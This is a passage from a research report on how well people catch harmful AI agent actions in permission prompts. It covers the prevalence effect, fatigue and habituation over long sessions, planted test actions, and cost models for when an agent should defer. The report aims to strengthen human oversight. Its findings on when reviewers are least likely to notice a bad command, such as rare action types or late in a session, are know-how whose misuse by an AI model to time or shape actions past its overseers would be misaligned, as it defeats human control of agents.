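The identity is arithmetic, so it also holds for agent actions, but the size of the covariance does not carry over from image labeling. People who label galaxies or animals usually see the same image as the model, while a person reviewing an agent's command may know more than the agent about what they want and less about what the agent has done. The extra knowledge makes the reviewer's errors less likely to coincide with the agent's. The missing history adds misses, and these will fall mainly on deferred actions if the agent is unsure about the same actions whose history the reviewer can't see.

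Shi and colleagues' questions on agent plans come closest to the task in this report. Without help, groups of three raters missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans that were written out in detail. They missed 18.8% when they saw Sonnet's candidate answers, and 15.1% when Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in most of them. Accuracy on safe plans rose in both cases, which is consistent with the help making people readier to approve. These miss rates are far below the 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, but the raters had complete plans, no other work to do, and two colleagues who could outvote their mistakes.

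The benefit of a deferral message is the least likely result to transfer. Half of the images in Bondi and colleagues' experiment carried the note, which could make them stand out as the difficult ones. A coding agent's user sees only deferred actions, so a note on every prompt would not make any of them stand out. A message that distinguishes "I always ask before deleting" from "I am not sure this folder is a copy" might work better, but it would need its own test. If the miss rate rose by 11 percentage points, as it did among Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, the expected cost of each deferral would rise by 1.1, assuming a 10% chance of harm and the costs used earlier. That increase is more than five times the cost of the review.

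### Letting the rule draw the sample

An assessor can avoid estimating the covariance by measuring error directly on the actions that the deferral rule selects. They run the rule over recorded trajectories, choose at random from the actions it would defer, and have people other than the reviewers establish the right answers. Reviewers then judge these actions using the same prompt, message and context they would get in use. The measured error therefore includes the effects of both selection and the message. Anyone who also wants to compare the agent's answers with the reviewers' should collect the two separately, because a model may repeat answers it has seen. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

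A direct sample can also be much smaller than a study of overlap. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital should reject a model if it and the clinicians are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. With the error rates in their example, a model and clinicians whose errors are independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. In the example that opened this section, 50 deferred actions are enough to expose the problem. They would produce about 15 errors, giving an interval for the error rate of 19% to 44%, well above the average of 4.8%.

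The miss rate is harder to measure, because 50 deferred actions contain only four bad ones if the base rate is 8%. An assessor can plant more bad actions, provided the rule would have deferred them, and can check this by running each one through the rule first. The "clearly dangerous" commands in Anthropic's experiment might fail this check, because an agent that recognises such a command should block it without asking. A reviewer's miss rate on those commands therefore has little bearing on where to set the limits for deferral.

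The assessor needs a new sample when a change to the rule makes the agent defer additional actions. Suppose the operator in the opening example lowers the cut-off so that the agent defers 20% of its actions instead of 10%, and the additional ones are all easy. The reviewer's error rate on deferred actions falls from 30% to 16%. That drop doesn't mean the reviewer has improved, since they now make 3.2 errors per 100 proposed actions instead of 3.0. If the operator raises the cut-off instead, the assessor can reuse the old results for the actions that the new rule still defers.

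Even then, a small fresh sample is worth having, because the mix of cases can change how people judge each one. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when only 10% were. The images came from the same pool each time, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers, though their evidence for this is exploratory.

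Updating the agent's model requires a fresh sample even if the cut-off stays the same, because the new model may defer different actions.

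## When nearly every deferred action is harmless

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It can affect someone who has just started work, so it is separate from any decline over a long session. Bad actions are probably rare in most deferral queues, so a reviewer who did well on a test full of bad actions may do much worse on a real queue.

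In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people looked for a tool in displays of overlapping, see-through photographs. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the displays. People missed about 7% of the tools at 50%, but about 30% at 1%. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare.

In some of those misses, people may have pressed the usual button out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews research in which letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in easy searches but not in harder ones. An extra "Are you sure?" might therefore help a user who approved a command too quickly, but probably not one who saw nothing wrong with it.

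Psychologists had long known that people overlook rare signals when they monitor a screen for hours. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a medical scan stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt also stays on screen until the user answers, so the newer research is the closer comparison.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

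For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

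The two settings differed in stakes as well as prevalence, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, this should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic. The researchers could not test high prevalence in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary scans showed cancer.

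In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in airport staff too. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth, according to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Detection improved in the fourth set and stayed better in the fifth, when banned objects were rare again. Tiredness would have made detection worse, but practice may have contributed to the improvement.

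*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials had a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, with a criterion stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly changed, with a difference of 0.13 and an interval that included zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

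The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Few studies tested a prevalence below 1%, though many deferral queues may fall in that range. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggest that their task may have been too easy.

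In the game Airport Scanner, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they were less familiar with them. But the result suggests that how often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. Even if 1% of an agent's deferred actions are bad, a particular kind of bad action, such as sending a password to an outside address, may come up only once in several thousand prompts.

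### The criterion shift in numbers

On the bell-curve assumption, let k be the reviewer's criterion, measured in standard deviations above the average suspicion that harmless actions raise. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

The table shows the effect of moving the criterion from 0.75 to 2.0 for a reviewer with a sensitivity d′ of 1.5 and a queue of 10,000 actions, ten of them bad.

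| | k = 0.75 | k = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 23% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 2% |
| Bad actions caught, out of 10 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Harmless actions refused, out of 9,990 | 2,264 | 227 |

Overall accuracy rises from 77% to almost 98%, even though the reviewer's sensitivity has not changed and the number of bad actions caught falls by more than half.

This shift can be reasonable. If b is the base rate, H the cost of a harmful action and B the cost of blocking a good one, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

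k = d′/2 + ln[ (1 − b)B / (bH) ] / d′

When half the actions are bad and both errors cost the same, this gives a criterion of 0.75. In a queue with one bad action in 1,000, the earlier harm cost of 100 would not justify any reviews, because the expected harm per action would be 0.1 and a review costs 0.2. If H is instead 1,000 and B is still 5, the best criterion is about 1.8, and even a reviewer who weighs the costs perfectly would miss 63% of the bad actions. A reviewer who kept the criterion at 0.75 would catch more of them but refuse so many harmless actions that approving everything would cost less.

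Misses can also rise because people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Inattention would reduce false alarms less than a shift in criterion would. If the reviewer in the table kept the criterion at 0.75 but approved 60% of actions without looking, the miss rate would again be 69%, but the false-alarm rate would be 9% instead of 2%.

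Inattention fits the mammography results at least as well as a pure criterion shift does. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, and d′ was about 1.8 and 1.4 respectively. If the radiologists had passed a fifth of the clinic scans as normal without really looking, but otherwise performed as they did in the laboratory, they would have missed 30% of cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 22%, both close to the rates observed in the clinic. But there were only 50 scans of each kind, and the two settings differed, so the results don't prove that the radiologists' attention wandered.

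### What a half-bad test set predicts

An assessor who tested the reviewer in the table on a set where half the actions were bad might find a miss rate of 23%, and expect the reviewer to catch about eight of the ten bad actions in the live queue. If the reviewer's criterion in the live queue is 2.0, the reviewer will catch about three, and the test would also overstate the false-alarm rate tenfold.

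Both errors affect the deferral limits, the lowest and highest chances of harm at which deferring is the best choice. With the original costs (H = 100, B = 5 and 0.2 per review), the limits are 1.7% and 13.8% when calculated from the test results, but 1.0% and 6.3% when calculated from the reviewer's actual rates. For an action with a 10% chance of harm, the expected cost of deferring would be 3.5 based on the test results, below the 4.5 for blocking. Based on the actual rates, it would be 7.2, so blocking would be better.

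A test set in which half the actions are harmful is still an efficient way to measure sensitivity, because it contains plenty of both kinds of action. The assessor can then estimate the criterion from the live queue, which has enough harmless actions to make the false-alarm rate easy to measure. For the reviewer above, a d′ of 1.5 on the test and a false-alarm rate of 2.3% in the live queue imply a criterion of 2.0 and a miss rate of 69%.

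This shortcut assumes that sensitivity is the same in both settings. For the mammography results, it would have given a miss rate of 17% in the clinic, but radiologists there missed 30% of cancers. So the estimate is better treated as a lower limit on the miss rate until a test with some planted actions confirms it.

### Planted images, bursts and feedback

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection systems, which insert a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. When a screener detects the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems and cites research that found higher detection in airports that had adopted them than in those that had not.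 Screeners also said the planted images made the work more engaging. Independent evaluation is difficult because the performance data are classified.

Becker and colleagues tested planting on students who searched for letters. In one experiment, 81 students looked for two letters that each appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials, with 80% of the planted targets showing one letter and 20% the other. Detection of the often-planted letter in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been due to chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that was never planted did not improve. If this carries over to agents, planting dangerous deletions could make users better at catching deletions but no better at catching data leaks. The catch rate on planted actions would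 then overstate how often users catch kinds of harm that were never planted.

People in these experiments detected more targets without raising more false alarms, but the letters were easy to tell apart. Chen and Howe had people look for simulated tumours that resembled the background. They compared two readers per image, as in Australian breast screening, with one reader who also received many planted tumours. Planting raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. Detection probably improved, but the false-alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20%, and readers showed no improvement in telling images with tumours from those without. The groups were small, and the two arrangements differed in the number of readers as well as the planting. Still, many doubtful agent actions are probably hard to judge, as the tumours were, and a 20% false-alarm rate would mean refusing 200 of every 1,000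 harmless actions.

An alternative is to add short bursts in which threats are common. In 2007, Wolfe's group gave people 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained threats, and added ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained threats. People received feedback only during the bursts. Chen and Howe report that misses in the ordinary trials were no longer elevated, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of the group's seven remedies that improved detection of rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help. The bursts added 40% to the workload, and their effect can fade within a few dozen trials, somewhat as developers' extra care faded soon after a visible failure.

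Feedback on ordinary cases can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was larger by 0.97 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 1.86) when people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that there was nothing to find. An operator who tells users after each approval that the command was harmless might therefore increase misses. With feedback on planted bad actions, reviewers instead learn which ones they missed.

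Misleading feedback can make people raise too many false alarms instead. In a simulated screening task, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, told people they had missed more cancers than they really had, and people became too ready to report one. An operator who misled staff this way would probably lose their trust once the staff found out.

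### How planting changes the miss rate

Planting bad actions more frequently gives an assessor results sooner, but it also changes the conditions the assessor wants to measure. Suppose one deferred action in 1,000 is bad and a user answers 100 prompts a day. Planting one bad action per 1,000 real ones doubles how often bad actions appear, and collecting 50 answers to planted actions takes 500 days. Planting one per 20 shortens that to ten days but makes bad actions nearly 50 times as common as they normally are.

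Planting mostly bad actions may also distort the false-alarm rate. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes the abstract of a baggage experiment in which 98% of bags contained a target. The criterion moved in the opposite direction from when targets are rare, and false alarms rose.

Pooling results from many users avoids most of this. With 100 users, the slower schedule would produce 50 answers in five days. Anthropic's experiment planted only one command per tester, so no earlier planted command could affect an answer.

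An operator who plans to keep planting actions at the same rate has less reason to worry that planting changes how reviewers behave, because reviewers will keep working under the same conditions. The measured miss rate then applies to the kinds of action the operator plants, but only while the planting continues.

### From images to commands

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. No published experiment seems to vary how often an agent's proposed actions are bad and measure how well people catch them. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, varied the kind of defect in an agent's code but not how often defects occurred. Bad actions were far more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, but the studies differed in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of prevalence.

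People searching pictures miss rare targets partly because they stop looking too soon. Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that planting reduced misses mainly by making people more likely to look at the target at all. A reviewer scrolling through a long trajectory or a large code change could also stop too soon. This is less likely with a one-line command, where the hard part is usually working out what it would do.

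When people judge items one at a time, rarity can have the opposite effect. In categorisation experiments without feedback, described by Caruso and colleagues, people counted more borderline items as members of a category once it became rare. Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy study found a similar tendency, with people doubting long runs of the same answer. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a dangerous command might likewise start refusing mildly odd ones. In face matching and in spotting road hazards, the usual prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback.

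When users of coding agents approve a command, it runs and usually nothing goes wrong. This feedback might enlarge the effect, as repeated confirmation does in the laboratory, but it is incomplete. A leak may go unnoticed for months, and users never learn what a refused command would have done. An operator could test the direction of the effect by randomly giving some users one planted action per 1,000 prompts and others one per 50, then comparing both groups' answers to the same later planted actions and to similar harmless ones.

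## How accuracy changes as reviews accumulate

When harmful actions are rare, reviewers can miss more of them from the first prompt, and a long session may lower their catch rate further. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers each saw one planted dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed flat regardless of session length.

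A fall of this size would change when an agent should defer. With the losses used earlier and a false-alarm rate of 3%, asking a reviewer who catches 17% of bad actions is the best choice when the chance of harm is between 2.0% and 5.3%, but asking one who catches 5% is never the best choice.

### What the fall from 17% to 5% shows

Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the planted command at random. If the position wasn't random, testers who saw the command early may have differed in task, pace or experience from those who saw it late.

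Randomizing position would still leave one difference between the early and late groups, because only people with long sessions can reach 50 prompts. A tester who reads every command may finish the session after 30, while one who approves everything immediately gets through 80. The late group would then contain a larger share of people who had never read the prompts.

Selection alone could produce the whole fall from 17% to 5%, but only if it were very strong. For example, if careful testers refused 25% of dangerous commands throughout the session and quick ones refused 3%, careful testers would have to make up 64% of the early group and 9% of the late group. A mixture of selection and real decline in individual testers seems more likely.

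Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, but the overall catch rate of 13.6% limits how many could have. If no part of the session had a catch rate above 17%, at most about 28% of testers, or roughly 300, can have been in the late group. With 300 testers, the 95% interval around 5% would run from 3% to 8%. With 40, it would run from 1% to 17%, which reaches the early rate.

The classifier blocked early and late commands at about the same rate, which is some evidence that the late ones were no harder. It isn't conclusive, because people and classifiers can find different commands hard.

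### Three processes that look like tiredness

If testers did change, there are at least three possible reasons. The vigilance decrement is a decline in attention over time on a monotonous task. Habituation is a weaker response to something seen many times. Mental fatigue comes from making many demanding decisions. The table gives the usual predictions for each, though they can occur together.

| | Vigilance decrement | Habituation | Mental fatigue |
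|---|---|---|---|
| Depends mainly on | Minutes spent watching | Number of similar prompts | Number of hard decisions, hours worked |
| Misses | Rise, mostly in the first half hour | Rise | Rise |
| False alarms | Fall if the criterion becomes stricter | Fall, because people approve without reading | Rise if judgment gets worse, fall if people settle for approving |
| Decision time | Longer | Shorter | Longer, until people stop trying |
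| After a break | Recovers | Recovers partly, and more if the prompt looks different | Recovers with rest or sleep |

Anthropic did not report the testers' false-alarm rate, which would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session. If they later approved more commands without looking, refusals of harmless and dangerous commands would fall by the same factor, taking the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%. If they only raised their criterion for refusing, the rate would drop to about 0.5% under the bell-curve assumption. If the rate stayed at 3%, they would have become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, with d′ falling from about 0.9 to 0.2.

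People can also review less because they have come to trust the agent through experience, even when they aren't tired. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking the system's work at first, but said that "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Rest wouldn't reverse that change. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Those accounts fit habituation, trust and haste about equally well.

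Two experiments on agent actions were too short to show much decline in accuracy. In Yan's study, people who judged all 18 actions blocked at least as much overreach as those who judged ten, but they spent an average of only 142 seconds on all their decisions. Hossain and colleagues included the order of the 12 requests each person judged in their statistical model, but they don't report its effect. Their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people little chance to get used to harmless ones.

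### Radar, clocks and baggage

Research on the vigilance decrement began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes of a shift and fewer aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump of two positions instead of the usual one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes.

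Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* and describe a 1995 meta-analysis, which found that the decline is largest when events come quickly or when people have to compare each event with one they remember. Users who aren't in a hurry can answer permission prompts at their own pace, but they often have to compare a command with the usual ones to judge whether it is odd.

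Field evidence is scarce and less consistent than the laboratory evidence. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues searched a medical database and counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement, but they found only four earlier studies of real work. One was the wartime radar report, which gives few details of its methods. A later study mixed simulated signals into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators.

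In the third study, airport screeners either worked for the usual 20 minutes or chose their own breaks within sessions of up to an hour. The two groups detected simulated threats equally well, but detection declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate. That decline could matter for someone who supervises several agents at once and always has another prompt waiting. The fourth study looked at breast screening in Norway.

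### Repeated warnings and clinical alerts

Security warnings are more like permission prompts than radar is, because warnings and prompts both interrupt other work and usually concern something harmless. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested risk warnings for chatbot users, cites research in which people paid less attention to security warnings and followed them less often as the warnings were repeated.

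The most relevant experiments followed the same people over time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined, then recovered at least partly between days. It declined much less when the warning's appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment with warnings about phone apps' permissions, people's adherence to the warnings also fell substantially, but it fell less when the design kept changing.

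This pattern suggests that reviews from previous days may still affect accuracy. A developer who has approved thousands of similar prompts may begin the day already habituated, so an experiment with new users would overstate that developer's early catch rate. The pattern also suggests changing the prompt's appearance for unusual actions, though if an operator changed it for every action, users would eventually get used to the changes too.

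Doctors have a similar problem with software that warns them about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

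However, acceptance did not depend on clinicians' workload, and it did not decline over time for newly introduced reminders, so exposure alone doesn't explain the results well. Getting several reminders at once, or reminders with no new information, seems to matter more. The study was observational, and acceptance doesn't measure accuracy, since a clinician who has already considered a reminder may be right to dismiss it the second time. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to a repeated reminder is asking again about a command the user approved ten minutes ago.

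Unlike most doctors, users of agents can also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Automatic approval by users contributed to 80, and some of these users had turned off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. According to Anthropic's August announcement, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

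These choices make accuracy harder to measure in ordinary use. If the most impatient users stop getting prompts, the people still answering late in a session may be unusually careful. The catch rate per prompt could stay level or rise even though people review fewer dangerous actions.

### The breast-screening trial

The largest test of whether review order can harm detection comes from mammography. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If both readers follow the same order and their attention declines, the last women get two inattentive readers. Reversing the order for one reader should give every woman at least one fairly fresh reader, so the pair should find more cancers.

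Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers find more cancers when they review a batch of mammograms in opposite orders. Their randomised trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.05 points, or one more cancer per 2,000 women, which is outside the confidence interval.

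The readers also disagreed no more often when they used opposite orders. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for attention to decline. The 2024 analysis therefore used the same data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers, that was over two hours of work. The analysis adjusted for the women's ages and whether they had attended before.

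| Position since the last break | Women recalled for more tests | Time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

As readers worked through a batch, they got faster and recalled fewer women, while the cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Recalls fell mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Recall rates fell in the same way for readers who went through the batch backwards, which suggests that easier cases late in the batch don't explain the drop. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of a given minimum length, so it wasn't caused by faster readers having longer sessions. Anthropic has not reported a similar check for its late group.

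Cancer detection did not change significantly, but it may still have declined modestly. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Under the bell-curve assumption, the shift in criterion implied by the recall rates would lower a reader's catch rate from 80% to about 75%, a relative fall of 6%. The data are therefore compatible with readers becoming slightly more reluctant to recall women and missing a few more cancers as a result, but not with anything close to the 70% relative fall from 17% to 5%.

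In Norway, where 148 radiologists read mammograms from 610,104 women, the number of cancers found did fall, by 5% over the first 100 cases in a session, while false alarms fell by 19%. That study was observational and left out cancers the radiologists missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women, but that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because of how readily its readers recalled women to begin with. If a reader recalls women on very slight signs and then becomes a little stricter, the recalls they stop making can be mainly false alarms.

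Users of coding agents, by contrast, refuse only about 3% of prompts, and testers missed 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so there may be few needless refusals left to eliminate. Screening readers are also trained specialists who read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year, know that a missed cancer can be fatal, and choose their own breaks. The trial is strong evidence that a long queue does not always ruin judgment, but it is weak evidence about people who approve commands while trying to finish another task.

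### Long shifts and parole hearings

The clearest signs of mental fatigue in radiology appear over a whole shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 8,062 images read by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours, 2% of reports had major discrepancies between the first and final reading, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies with longer shifts, higher workloads and later in a shift. Neither study assigned the workload at random, so the cases at the end of a shift may have been different or harder.

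Parole hearings are the most famous example of apparent decision fatigue. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose days included two food breaks. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. They proposed that repeated decisions wear judges down and lead them to keep things as they are, which here means refusing parole.

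Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect remained after they accounted for legal representation.

A separate problem is that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will leave mainly short refusals for the end of the session. Glöckner's simulations in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) showed that this alone could produce much of the apparent decline in favourable rulings.

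The objections leave the size of the effect, and possibly its existence, in doubt, though they don't prove that tired judges decide as well as fresh ones. Even taken at face value, the study measured how often judges approved requests, not how often they were right. It also gives no basis for predicting which way a tired reviewer of agent actions will err, because refusing is the easy answer for a parole judge, while a user who wants the agent to get on with its work finds it easier to approve.

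Both statistical problems could arise with an agent's prompts. Agents tend to read files at the start of a task and upload or delete things towards the end, so late prompts differ from early ones even when the reviewer doesn't change. Prompts that a user refuses may also take longer to handle, or end the session.

### What shape of decline the evidence supports

The evidence indicates that people approve more often as similar prompts accumulate, and probably decide faster, but it doesn't establish a formula for the change. Anthropic's two catch rates fit very different curves. If the rate starts at 17% and reaches 5% at the 50th prompt, it would be about 9% at the 25th prompt under exponential decline and 11% under straight-line decline. It would still be 17% if people kept their early standard until, say, the 40th prompt and then became less careful.

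Breast screening provides the best-measured curve, although it tracks how often readers recalled women for further tests, not how often they missed cancers. Recall rates fell more than three times as fast per case over the first 40 cases as they did afterwards. The rate restarted at about 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, compared with 5% after at least eight hours away, so a short break restored most of the initial rate. If people reviewing an agent's actions behave similarly, much of the change happens early and an "early" catch rate averaged over the first 20 prompts would hide it, which would be a reason to report the position of each planted action separately.

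The shape of the fatigue curve affects which design looks best. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the next approval more likely, then compared several rules for when to ask. The ranking of the rules changed depending on how strong the fatigue was assumed to be. Zhang and colleagues used a curve with a warm-up followed by a decline, with no recovery during the session. They also assumed this curve rather than fitting it to people reviewing agents.

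### What a study would need

An experiment to fit the curve would randomly assign each person a position for the planted command, such as the 5th, 15th, 30th, 60th or 100th prompt, before the session starts. Everyone would have to continue to the 100th prompt, so that the late groups contain the same kinds of people as the early ones. If some people drop out, the researchers should report how many in each group. They should also assign the commands to positions at random, so that no position gets the easier ones.

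About 100 people at each of two positions would usually be enough to detect a real fall from 17% to 5%. Around 220 at each position would give an interval of about four points either side of a 10% catch rate. Five positions would then take about 1,100 people, close to the number Anthropic hired. A study of that size could detect a sudden drop but not finer differences. For example, distinguishing the exponential from the straight line at the 25th prompt would take more than 4,000 people per group.

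Measuring the false-alarm rate would take little extra work, because participants already answer dozens of harmless prompts. Researchers would need to report how often participants refuse these prompts at each position in the sequence, and they should also record decision times. Faster answers with fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts would suggest habituation, while slower answers with more missed harmful actions and more false alarms would suggest mental fatigue.

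Randomising what happens just before the planted command would give a more direct test. Some people could have a 20-minute break, others could see a prompt with a new layout, and the rest could continue as before. If the new layout restores the catch rate, habituation is the likely cause. If only the break helps, lapsing attention or fatigue is more likely, and comparing people who had judged easy prompts with people who had judged hard ones could help separate the two. If neither helps, people may have come to trust the agent. Varying the pace of the prompts would show whether the decline depends on the number of prompts or the time spent.

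Measuring habituation over weeks requires a longer study. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides a tool's effect at a given time into an immediate effect and a habituation effect, which comes from earlier exposure. Earlier exposure can change how often people go along with the tool or which decisions they go along with. To test this for agent prompts, one group could review every action for a month while a second group starts only in the last week. Both groups would then receive the same planted command, and the difference in their catch rates would measure the effect of the earlier exposure.

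An operator can collect some of this evidence during normal use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether users disagree with the agent less often over time, and planting known errors to check whether users still catch them. A fall in disagreement is ambiguous, because it also happens when the agent improves. Planted errors can show a decline in the reviewer if the operator places them at random and counts the users who have turned their prompts off. The paper also recommends rotating people between tasks and sharing long oversight jobs among several people. An operator who adopts shifts could randomise their length and compare catch rates at the end of short and long shifts.

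## Choosing a model of the reviewer

A reviewer's miss rate can depend on what the prompt shows, how hard the deferred actions are to judge, how rare bad actions are and how many reviews the person has already done. A reviewer model estimates the reviewer's chance of error and may account for some of these factors. It can be as simple as two percentages or as complex as a neural network that tracks a person's reviews through a session. Complex models can account for more of these factors, but they need more recorded answers, and researchers have tested most of them only on simulated reviewers.

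### Two rates for every action

The simplest model has one miss rate and one false-alarm rate for all deferred actions. An assessor can estimate the two rates from planted bad actions and a labelled sample of ordinary prompts. If reviewers judge the planted actions in their normal queue, the rates already include the average effects of missing context, long sessions and the rarity of bad actions.

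This model fails when reviewers are better at judging some kinds of action than others. Suppose a team misses 20% of bad deletions and 40% of bad uploads. If the bad actions are half deletions and half uploads, the overall miss rate is 30%. If the agent then defers more uploads, so that they make up 80% of the bad actions, the miss rate rises to 36% even though the reviewers haven't changed.

Using a single miss rate for all actions also puts the deferral limits in the wrong place, even when the mix of actions stays the same. With the costs used earlier (100 for a harmful action, 5 for blocking a good one and 0.2 for a review), a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 30%, deferring is better than blocking when the chance of harm is below 13.3%. The correct limits are 18.7% for deletions and 10.4% for uploads. The agent would therefore block a deletion with a 15% chance of harm, although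 deferring it has a lower expected cost (3.33 rather than 4.25). It would defer an upload with a 12% chance of harm, although blocking it has a lower expected cost (4.40 rather than 5.13).

### A table of rates by type

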